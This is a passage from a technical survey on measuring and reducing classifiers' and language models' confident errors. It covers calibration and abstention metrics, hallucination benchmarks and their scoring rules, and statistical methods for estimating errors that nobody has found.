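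Chen's safeguard is to report accuracy and average confidence beside the count of confident errors. This would reveal the trick, since accuracy stays the same while average confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.63. In the thesis, the safeguard exposed the largest reduction on MRPC, from 387 confident errors to 313, because accuracy fell and average confidence dropped from 83.3% to 73.3%.

The figures in Chen's thesis suggest that the count fell because the retrained classifier was less accurate, although Chen attributed the fall to lower confidence. The count appears to include only texts that the classifier labelled correctly until the software altered them. On the 1,725 sentence pairs, the original classifier was right on 81.0% before the alterations and 15.9% afterwards, so the software overturned 1,123 right answers, which matches the number of errors Chen reports. The same calculation for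 the retrained classifier gives about 895. The share of these errors above the threshold was 34% before retraining and 35% after. The count therefore fell because the retrained classifier had fewer right answers for the software to overturn, and the count alone would make this loss of accuracy look like an improvement.

Averages still leave some doubt about where the confidence fell. Researchers could settle that by giving the average separately for right and wrong answers.

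### The Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration without bins. In its simplest form, it is the average of (c − o)², where c is the confidence and o is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better. Some researchers sum over all the classes, which doubles the score of a two-class model.

A wrong label at a confidence of 0.90 adds 0.81 to the Brier total and a right one adds 0.01, so the running example scores (100 × 0.81 + 900 × 0.01) / 1,000 = 0.09. After the division by 4, each error adds less, about 0.40, but each right answer adds more, 0.13. There are nine times as many right answers as errors, so the score worsens to 0.16. Correcting the white dogs improves it to 0.026. The Brier score is therefore right in both cases, while the count and ECE are each wrong in one.

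Splitting the score into three parts shows why:

Brier = Σ (n_b / N)(conf_b − acc_b)² − Σ (n_b / N)(acc_b − a)² + a(1 − a),

where a is the overall accuracy. The equation is exact if all predictions in a bin have the same confidence. The first part, called reliability, measures miscalibration much as ECE does. The second, resolution, is large when the model gives different confidences to inputs on which its accuracy differs. The third, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy.

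In the original example these are 0, 0 and 0.09. The zero for resolution means that the confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, which ECE doesn't show. The division by 4 raises the first part to 0.07 and leaves the others unchanged. Correcting the white dogs reduces the third part to about 0.02.

None of this shows whether the errors form groups. If the model had made 100 unrelated mistakes at the same confidence, the score and all three parts would be identical.

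### Risk–coverage curves

A model that may decline to answer is called a selective classifier. Ruggieri and Pugnana's (2025) survey of such methods, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, defines two quantities. Answer coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those answers. Lowering the confidence cut-off step by step and plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

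In the running example, all the confidences are equal. If the developers want answers for only half the pictures, they have to choose that half at random, and about 10% of the answers will still be wrong. The curve is therefore flat, and the AURC is 0.10.

Dividing the log-odds by 4 doesn't change this. The division keeps the predictions in the same order of confidence, so the model withholds the same ones at every level of coverage. Only the cut-off changes, from 0.90 to 0.63. The same is true of any rescaling that preserves the order, however much it changes the count.

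Suppose the developers instead make the model less confident about white dogs and black cats, so that it reports 0.55 on those 100 pictures and 0.90 on the rest. Its labels stay the same, but the curve changes greatly because the model can now abstain on exactly the pictures it gets wrong.

| Version of the model | Right labels | Average confidence | Confident errors at 0.65 | ECE | Brier score | AURC |
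|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 0.90 | 100 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Log-odds divided by 4 | 900 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| White dogs corrected | 980 | 0.90 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.026 | 0.02 |
| Doubtful about the 100 errors | 900 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.039 | 0.005 |

The model that is less confident where it fails ties with the rescaled model on the count but has the best AURC. The original model has the best ECE of the four, and the corrected model has the best Brier score.

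A user choosing between those two models needs the curve, not just the area under it, because the choice depends on whether the model has to answer everything. If it does, the corrected model makes 20 errors and the doubtful one makes 100. If the user can tolerate at most 1% errors and has people to handle the pictures the model leaves unanswered, the doubtful model can answer about 91% of all the pictures. The corrected model can't meet that limit at any coverage, because it makes its remaining errors, all on black cats, with the same confidence as its right answers.

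### Whether recalibration is a repair

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's confidences to match its accuracy more closely. Maurer and Bennette suggest it for users who have too few labels to retrain a classifier but enough to estimate how overconfident it is. They argue that corrected confidences let people take suitable precautions. Chen left such methods out of the thesis because they only process the model's output and don't improve its performance.

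Chen is right about the answers, but a wrong answer does less harm if someone checks it. Suppose a model reports 0.95 confidence on a class of inputs where it is right only 70% of the time, and the organisation reviews everything below 0.80. Recalibration lowers the confidence to 0.70, so a person now sees those errors.

The benefit of recalibration depends on using a fixed confidence cut-off. If the reviewers only have time for 100 pictures, they will take the 100 with the lowest confidence, and a recalibration that preserves the order leaves them with the same 100. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that a user can choose a cut-off on validation data, such as one that withholds 20% of cases, without calibrated confidences. Calibration is necessary when someone reads a confidence of 0.80 as an 80% chance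 of being correct.

In the running example, ECE is already zero, so a recalibration method that matches confidence to overall accuracy would change nothing, and all 100 errors would remain at 0.90. Dividing the log-odds by 4 would send all the errors to a reviewer who checks pictures below 0.80, but it would also send the 900 pictures that the model got right. Reviewers make mistakes too, and Ruggieri and Pugnana describe methods that account for the human's errors and the cost of asking when deciding which cases to pass on.

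"Calibration" can also cover methods that change answers. In *Fill In The Gaps*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024) used text generated by language models to calibrate classifiers on four language tasks. They report a 33% decrease in ECE and an "average up to 34% increase in accuracy". The accuracy gain can't come from rescaling alone. Someone who claims a repair should state how many labels changed, and in which direction. If none did, the repair may still be useful, but only through how people use the new confidences.

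### Calibration within groups

The obvious response to a zero ECE that hides two blind spots is to check calibration separately for different kinds of input. Multicalibration makes this a formal requirement. Given a list of groups, which may overlap, confidence has to match accuracy within each of them. For every group G and every confidence level v,

|share of right labels among inputs in G with confidence v − v| ≤ α,

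where α is a small tolerance. In practice, auditors skip combinations with too few inputs to measure.

Suppose the 900 familiar pictures are 480 black dogs, 320 white cats and 100 brown cats, and the developers check the model's calibration by colour. The model is right on 320 of 400 white animals (80%), 480 of 500 black animals (96%) and all 100 brown ones. It fails the check on every group because its confidence is 0.90 for all of them. Correcting the confidences to 0.80, 0.96 and 1.00 changes how the pictures rank by confidence, which a single rescaling could not do. If the model then withholds its answers on white animals, its error rate on the rest is 3.3%.

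But the model still mislabels the 80 white dogs confidently, at 0.80, and its confidence when it mislabels the 20 black cats has risen to 0.96. Colour was a sensible thing to check, but it was too coarse a category.

With "white dogs" on the list, the check would show an accuracy of 0%. The correction would lower the probability of "cat" to zero for these pictures, and the label would switch to "dog". Calibration within a narrow enough group can therefore correct wrong answers. But software would have to recognise white dogs in new pictures without being told their true label, which this classifier can't do.

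Auditors have to name the groups in advance, or at least limit them to a family such as "everything a short rule about colour, size and background can describe", and the audit will miss any blind spot outside that family. If they included every possible group, the set of all the model's errors would be one of them, with an accuracy of 0%, and only a model that never makes a confident error could pass.

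Methods such as Domino and PlaneSpot could suggest groups to add. The auditors would then have to test the suggestions on new data, because a model looks overconfident on almost any group picked for its errors when it is measured on the data the group came from. Accuracy is also hard to estimate precisely on small groups. Twenty examples of black cats are enough to detect a model that always gets them wrong, but far too few to tell 80% accuracy from 90%.

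### How the scoring of abstention changed

By 2022, four research communities were studying ways to detect a classifier's errors, each with its own tests. Jaeger and colleagues objected that these tests left out relevant competing methods and mostly didn't cover the changes in inputs that cause errors in practice. Some tests measured whether a method could recognise unusual inputs, even though the classifier might label those correctly and fail on ordinary ones.

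They also objected to the failure AUROC, a popular ranking score that measures the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Many methods for producing better confidences change how the classifier is trained, and so change which answers are wrong. A method that damages the classifier can improve its score by adding errors that are easy to detect. Conversely, if retraining to repair a model removes the easy-to-detect errors and leaves the hard-to-detect ones, the failure AUROC can fall although the model has improved.

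Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC because it reflects both the number of errors and how well confidence separates them from right answers. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, had beaten a simpler method by failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. The simpler method averages the classifier's output over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. This averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the simpler method had the better AURC, at 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100 (lower is better). Jaeger and colleagues also tested published methods across a wide range of datasets and changes in the inputs, and none consistently beat the classifier's ordinary confidence score.

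They also found that collecting errors at "100% confidence" can be misleading, because computers round very high confidences to exactly 1, which erases the order among them. For one large image classifier on CIFAR-10, rounding at the standard 32-bit precision affected about 82% of the predictions. Recalculating the confidences at 64-bit precision raised the failure AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95.

Two years later, several of the same researchers were part of a group that criticised AURC itself. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) showed that a few errors can dominate it. Selective risk is the number of errors divided by the number of answers given. If a model's most confident prediction is wrong, that error alone makes selective risk 100% when the model answers one input, 50% when it answers two, and so on. Among 1,000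 predictions, an error in the most confident one adds nearly 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking.

Traub and colleagues proposed dividing by the number of all inputs instead, answered or not. The area under the resulting curve, AUGRC, is the average rate of undetected errors, and the error at the top counts only about twice as much as the one in the middle. It can be calculated from the accuracy a and the failure AUROC A:

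AUGRC = (1 − A) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

In the running example, a = 0.9, and A = 0.5 because the model's confidences are uninformative, so the AUGRC is 0.05. It is still 0.05 after the division by 4. It falls to 0.01 when the white dogs are corrected, and it is 0.005 for the doubtful model.

Because AURC gives more weight to the most confident errors, a few of them can decide a comparison. Traub and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, one method had a better AURC than another with both higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking, because of a handful of the second method's 446 errors. They found ambiguous images and wrong labels among the most confident errors. In a comparison of 13 methods, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. A team may still prefer AURC because it worries about confident errors, but it should at least inspect the most confident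 ones by eye.

### Abstention when the inputs change

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a selective classifier's accuracy with the best that any ranking of the inputs could achieve. With a perfect ranking, a model that is right on 90% of inputs could answer 90% of them without a mistake. They call the shortfall from this ideal the selective-classification gap. In the running example, the gap is ten percentage points when the model answers half the pictures.

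"What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?" traces the gap between a model's abstention curve and the curve for a perfect ranking to five sources: labels that nobody could predict from the input, a model too simple for the task, a poor ranking of inputs by confidence, chance in a finite test set, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. Order-preserving recalibration does little to improve the ranking. Methods that also use the features of the input can do more, because they can give different confidences to two inputs that the model scored alike.

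Earlier studies disagreed about whether calibration helps a model abstain. Rabanser and Papernot attribute much of the conflict to the type of calibration. Even temperature scaling, the common method of dividing a network's scores by a constant, is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of inputs by confidence only when there are two classes. With three or more, an input with one close competing class and an input with several can swap places in the ranking.

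The gap between a model's accuracy and its bound widens when the inputs change. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), Rabanser's dissertation, reports tests on photographs with five levels of artificial corruption and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the changes became more severe, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below its bound, which means the model got worse at abstaining on the inputs it would get wrong.

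*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found an even worse result for models that interpret satellite images. On clean data, withholding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on the rest. As the images became more corrupted, the improvement shrank to nothing, and for the most overconfident models it turned negative, meaning the withheld predictions were more accurate than the rest. Neither a risk–coverage curve from clean validation data nor the models' own confidences would have revealed this.

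The choice of score is still unsettled. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tests error detection on corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and pictures selected because they fool classifiers, and reserves a further collection of everyday objects for a final test. Its main score is the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the lowest value possible at the model's accuracy. AUGRC and AUROC are secondary scores. The subtraction is meant to allow fair comparisons between models of different accuracy, but Traub and colleagues had already pointed to evidence that it doesn't fully do so. The running example shows the same problem, because correcting the white dogs lowers the excess AURC from 0.095 to 0.020 even though the confidences are as useless for finding the remaining errors as before.

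A model can also abstain for reasons other than low confidence. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish abstaining near the boundary between classes from abstaining on inputs unlike the training data. In one of their examples, a medical system declines to make predictions for patients younger than any it was trained on. A detector of such inputs might catch white dogs that the classifier confidently calls cats, and its score can replace the model's confidence in a risk–coverage curve. But the detectors that Jaeger and colleagues tested did best on inputs wildly different from the training data, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. On subtler changes, such as new varieties of a familiar class, the ordinary confidence score usually did better.

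## Measuring confident errors in language models that answer in free text

The classifier in the running example can only answer "cat" or "dog", so researchers can check each answer against one label. A language model asked when a philosopher coined a phrase can reply with a year, a paragraph, a hedge or a refusal, usually without a confidence score. To count its confident errors, researchers have to decide which replies are wrong and how confident the model was, and both steps introduce measurement errors.

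### Grading the answers

Short factual questions are the easiest to grade. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a test of such questions, with each reply graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Tests can have thousands of questions, so another language model often does the grading. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, o3-mini extracts the final answer from each reply and compares it with the answer key. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, a different judge or prompt could change the result in edge cases, such as how precise a number has to be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds that such graders may occasionally accept a model's bluffed wrong answer.

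Even a fairly accurate grader can distort the measured effect of a repair. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with high confidence and 50 are wrong. The grader rejects 3% of the right answers and accepts 10% of the wrong ones, so it reports about 74 confident errors, 29 of which are right answers. A repair then halves the true number of confident errors to 25. The grader now reports about 52, a reduction of 30% instead of 50%. As the model improves, wrongly rejected answers make up a larger share of the count.

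Answer keys contain mistakes too. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's creators partly replicated the finding. When the key is wrong, a true answer given with justified confidence is counted as a confident error.

With longer replies, evaluators must decide what to count as an error. Kalai and colleagues count a biography with one or more false statements as a single error, but they concede that it would be natural to measure degrees of error. *KGHaluBench* (2026) first checks whether a reply fits the description of the person or thing in question, and checks individual facts only if it does.

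### Obtaining a confidence

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of that exact wording, but many wordings can express the same answer. Suppose a model asked to name the capital of Australia writes "Sydney" with a probability of 0.45, "It's Sydney" with 0.40 and "Canberra" with 0.15. No single reply reaches a threshold of 0.65, although the model names the wrong city 85% of the time.

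Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the question repeatedly and measuring how often the model gives the same answer. In the example, agreement would be about 85%, so the error would count as confident. This method multiplies the computation needed, and someone has to decide which replies mean the same thing. It also requires some randomness in the model's output. Scale Labs runs models on Humanity's Last Exam with the randomness setting at zero where possible, and repeated answers would then almost always agree, even on questions where they would otherwise vary.

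The easiest method is to ask the model for a confidence percentage along with its answer, as Scale Labs does. That number depends partly on how the model tends to report confidence. In 2025, Scale AI tested four OpenAI models on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems, and all four answered 96–97% correctly. Three had an average stated confidence of 99% or 100%, but o3's was only 84%. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would therefore mean something different for o3 than for the others.

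These methods can classify different errors as confident. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Each answer implied that the model knew the date, which would make all three confident errors. None of them counts as confident if confidence is measured by agreement between answers, since no date came up twice. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. One of those wrong answers must have come up at least five times, so checking agreement gives a much weaker warning of error here.

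Wu and Xiao's tests of DeepSeek V4 Flash, described in the first section, support the same conclusion. If an error counted as confident only when the model repeated it in all ten further samples, 41% of its errors on invented vocabularies would qualify. On redefined common words, the model's stated confidence didn't help identify errors. These results show that neither repetition nor stated confidence can safely replace the other, but because they come from different questions, they don't show how often the two measures would disagree about a particular error.

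Researchers who report fewer confident errors after a repair should say how they measured the model's confidence, and use the same method before and after.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many tests let the model decline to answer instead of using confidence scores. Whether the model should answer or decline then depends on the scoring. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual scoring encourages confident errors.

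Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a chance p of being right earns p points on average by guessing, so guessing beats declining whenever p is above zero. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. The second model scores 64 instead of 60, but makes 36 errors that the first avoided.

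Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale, but an "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains made-up facts. They conclude that adding more tests for made-up facts won't help much as long as the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the grading still favors guessing over admitting ignorance when the search finds nothing.

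The survey of benchmarks shows that there is an incentive to guess, but it doesn't measure how much of a model's guessing comes from that incentive. Kalai and colleagues also give other causes, including initial training on a large body of text, which produces errors before developers tune the model for any test.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to tell the model, in each question, to answer only if its confidence is above some level t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

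p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but that contradicts their formula. A penalty of 2 would make it worthwhile to answer from a confidence of about 67%.) The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

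Here t serves as the threshold τ in the definition of a confident error. If the model follows the instruction, its confidence exceeded t for every wrong answer it gives. Researchers can check this without obtaining a confidence score from the model. They ask the same questions with t set at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and see whether fewer than 50%, 25% and 10% of the answers, respectively, are wrong. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioural calibration and leave open whether existing models have it.

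Other tests had already penalised wrong answers, but mostly without telling the model how large the penalty was. Kalai and colleagues consider that unfair, because how cautious a model should be depends on the penalty. They also want the rule added to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software, and not just to specialised tests. They acknowledge that their three categories are crude. A small slip is penalised as heavily as a dangerous falsehood, and a model can express doubt in other ways, such as leaving out a detail or asking a question.

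### Two models on SimpleQA

A companion post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. An accuracy leaderboard would rank o4-mini first.

Per 100 questions, the newer model gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones than o4-mini. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51. With the 3-point penalty for t = 0.75, the scores are −56 and −201. The newer model scores clearly better, but it would have scored higher still by declining every question. OpenAI's comparison doesn't show how either model would have answered if told about such a penalty, so that judgment is slightly harsh.

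The size of the improvement depends on what the number of wrong answers is divided by. KGHaluBench divides the wrong answers in its first stage by the number of questions the model attempted. AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by all the questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined. These two measures and a plain error rate give three different reductions when applied to the SimpleQA results.

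| Share of wrong answers among | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 26% | 65% |
| Questions the model attempted | 76% | 54% | 29% |
| Questions the model didn't get right | 99% | 33% | 66% |

Researchers have called both of the last two measures the "hallucination rate". Someone who relies on the answers the model gives will care most about the middle row, where more than half of the newer model's answers were still wrong. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a repair, because the two models differ in more than their willingness to decline.

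### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam gives no credit for declining, but Scale Labs publishes a calibration error beside each model's accuracy. A model can therefore give its best guess and state a low confidence percentage to indicate that it is only a guess. This variant of the previous section's calibration error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

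*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reported that language models had low accuracy and poor calibration at the test's release. Scale Labs puts the first results at below 10% accuracy, with calibration errors above 80%. By late 2026, the leading entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The next two were almost equal in accuracy, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20% and 51%.

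A model that claimed to be certain of every answer and was right 46.4% of the time would have a calibration error of about 54%. The entry with an error of 51% is close to that, so on average users could learn almost nothing from its stated confidence about how often it was wrong. The entry with an error of 20% must have stated much lower confidences, since an average above about 70% would have produced a larger error. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, which makes these two look the same.

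The early calibration errors are partly a product of how the organisers chose the questions. Contributors submitted more than 70,000 questions, and only about 13,000 passed a first filter. Questions without multiple-choice options could pass only if several leading models got them wrong. Even a well-calibrated model makes some confident errors, and a filter that keeps only the questions it got wrong will keep those errors, so the model will look badly overconfident on the resulting test. The effect should be weaker for models released later, because their errors didn't influence the selection, though they may share weaknesses with the older models.

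The Center for AI Safety, which created this exam with Scale AI, also uses calibration on it to rank models on safety. The ranking averages calibration with results from five other tests, including one of resistance to jailbreaks, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*. A model can therefore rise in that ranking for reasons unrelated to its confident errors.

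### Net scores on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Its first version had 6,000 questions, which an automated system wrote from authoritative sources. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the prompt tells the model to give just the answer and that admitting it doesn't know is better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5, except that the prompt doesn't state the size of the penalty.

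Only three leading models scored above zero when the benchmark came out. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy of any model. Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% of the rest and GPT-5 to 81%, so their scores were about 0 and −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% correctly but had the highest score, 4.8, because it gave wrong answers to only about 31% of all questions.

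The results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, are much better. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 and gives wrong answers to 11% of the questions it doesn't get right. These figures imply that it is right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it is wrong on about 22%. Per 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gives about nine fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones. Right-or-wrong grading would rank Claude Fable 5.1 higher.

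Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of wrong answers among questions a model didn't get right, but that figure is misleading by itself. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the version of the test in use in September 2026. It achieved that rate by giving hardly any complete answers to questions it couldn't get right, which is good but doesn't make it a useful source of facts. On the newer version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three by net score, so it can be right on no more than about 48% of the questions.

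Version 1.1 left out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed. A developer who tested the original model on the first version and the repaired model on version 1.1 would be comparing scores from two different tests. Training on published questions seems to be less of a problem, since scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

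### Training a model to state its uncertainty

Kalai and colleagues want to change the tests, while *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Models trained this way to reason before answering have become better at hard questions. But when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model loses no reward by guessing. Damani and colleagues say that such training often worsens calibration and leads to more wrong answers in other subjects.

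Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, has the model state a confidence q after its reasoning, and includes the Brier score in the reward:

reward = o − (q − o)²,

where o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 gets −0.81, and one with 0.1 gets only −0.01. A right answer gets 0.99 with a confidence of 0.9 and 0.19 with 0.1. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states exactly p, and it then equals p². The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and being honest about its chances.

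Damani and colleagues report that the method improves both accuracy and calibration, which would mean it doesn't sacrifice correct answers for better calibration. The important comparison is with the same training under a plain right-or-wrong reward, because reinforcement learning usually improves accuracy by itself.

Users can still lose right answers when they decide which answers to ignore. Suppose a retrained model gives 60 right and 40 wrong answers to 100 questions, and a user discards those with a stated confidence below 0.75. If this removes 30 wrong answers and 12 right ones, 48 right and 10 wrong remain. With 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 3 for a wrong one, the score rises from −60 to 18. Under right-or-wrong grading, it falls from 60 to 48. A study of such a repair should report the errors avoided and the right answers lost at each cut-off users might choose, because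 average accuracy and calibration don't include these numbers.

The other obvious repair, teaching the model the facts it lacks, can backfire. Kalai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning a model on new information first reduced its rate of made-up facts and later increased it. Whether developers report a success may therefore depend on when they stop training.

### What a single rate hides

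None of these scores shows whether a model's errors form blind spots. Suppose two models each get 300 of the 6,000 questions in the original AA-Omniscience wrong, and both get the same number right. One model's errors are scattered over every subject, while the other's include 100 on a single topic, say pension law, on which it is always wrong. The two models still have identical net scores and hallucination rates.

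Artificial Analysis breaks its net scores down by subject area, and by programming language for software questions. This helps if a blind spot matches one of those categories. With about 1,000 questions per area, 100 errors on pension law would noticeably lower the law score, but the breakdown wouldn't show that pensions were the cause.

Some kinds of error occur in every subject. Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical argument that a model that has completed only its first stage of training will make up arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, at a rate no lower than the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Medicine, law and the humanities all contain obscure facts of this kind, so a table that sorts errors by subject would spread these errors over all its rows.

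The questions also differ from the ones people ask. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that earlier models got wrong, and Artificial Analysis dropped questions that most models could answer. This makes it easier to tell good models apart, but the resulting error rates don't predict how often a model will mislead its users.

A repair can improve these scores without reducing a blind spot. Suppose the second model learns to decline the 200 questions that account for its scattered errors and nothing else changes, so it still gets every question on pension law wrong. Its wrong answers fall from 300 to 100, its hallucination rate falls by two thirds and its net score rises by more than three points.

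## Estimating the confident errors nobody has found

The errors on pension law are easy to count because AA-Omniscience has an answer key for every question. Someone who searches a model in use has only the discovered set, and its size doesn't show what share of all the confident errors it contains. The 50 white dogs that Search A found are half of the errors in the running example, but in another model, 50 errors could be 1% of the total. Planting blind spots provides a known total only for a model trained or altered for the test. For any other model, the total has to be estimated, and every method of estimating it relies on assumptions about how the known errors were found.

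### A random audit

The simplest way to estimate the number of confident errors is to label a random sample of confident predictions and count the errors. Suppose the developers have 100,000 pictures in the same proportions as the original 1,000, and they label a random 200. If the model got 20 of those wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 6.6% to 14.9%. That interval corresponds to between 6,600 and 14,900 confident errors in the whole collection. An earlier search that found 500 of them would have found between about 3% and 8%.

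This estimate requires correct labels and a sample in which every confident prediction had an equal chance of being selected. The standard check in Beat the Machine doesn't meet the second condition, so to get an overall error rate, Attenberg and colleagues would have had to weight the error rate in each confidence range by the number of predictions in that range.

An audit without a single error doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean audit of n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

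p = 3/n,

so a clean audit of 300 items rules out rates above about 1% at the usual 95% level. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the exact number for a rate of 1% at 299 and credits the general result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983.

A small audit can easily miss the errors that remain after a repair. Once the repair has corrected the white dogs, the remaining errors are all on black cats and affect 2% of the pictures. A random sample of 50 pictures has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of missing them all, and a sample of 150 has about a 5% chance. If an audit of 50 pictures finds no errors, developers can claim only that the error rate is below about 6%, which would be true even if the model mislabelled every black cat.

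Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result supports the claim that a repair has halved a failure rate, using the example of AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. If the old rate was 1%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, which is good evidence for the claim. Exactly one failure would still be about seven times as likely at the lower rate, since a rate of 1% should produce about five failures. But if the old rate was 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at half that rate. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result less than doubles the odds that a repair has halved the rate if the old rate was below about one in 70,000.

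These calculations assume that the trials are roughly independent, so ten rewordings of one prompt shouldn't count as ten trials. Kaur treats the resemblance between test prompts and real use as a separate condition, which adding more prompts can't satisfy by itself.

### Correcting for an uneven search

In a random audit, most labels go to predictions that turn out to be right. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) reduces this waste by oversampling items that are likely to be wrong, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

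Suppose the developers suspect that white animals cause trouble. They label 160 of the 400 white animals in the running example and 60 of the other 600 pictures, and they find 32 white dogs and two black cats that the model got wrong. The raw error rate is 34 out of 220, or 15.5%, which is too high because they over-sampled the difficult pictures. But each labelled white animal represents 2.5 pictures, and each of the others represents ten. The weighted total is 32 × 2.5 + 2 × 10 = 100 errors, which is correct. (Other samples of the same size would give somewhat different totals.)

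Active testing does this item by item, updating its guesses after each label. With a pool of N items and a budget of M labels, the estimated error rate is

R = (1/M) Σ v_m · L_m, where
v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1).

L_m is 1 if the m-th labelled item is a confident error and 0 otherwise, and q_m is the probability that the search would pick that item from those remaining. If the search picks at random, every weight is 1. If the search was twice as likely as a random draw to pick an item, that item's weight is close to one half, as long as the budget is small compared with the pool.

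The gain from active testing depends on how well someone can guess where the errors are. Kossen and colleagues tested image classifiers, using a group of separately trained networks to guess. To reach the same precision, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Guessing from the classifier's own uncertainty was much less reliable. In one test with little training data, it did worse than random sampling. In another, it underestimated the loss on some inputs by orders of magnitude because the classifier was confidently wrong about them. The group of networks caught most of these cases. It is therefore better to use a different model to guide the sampling when estimating the number of confident errors.

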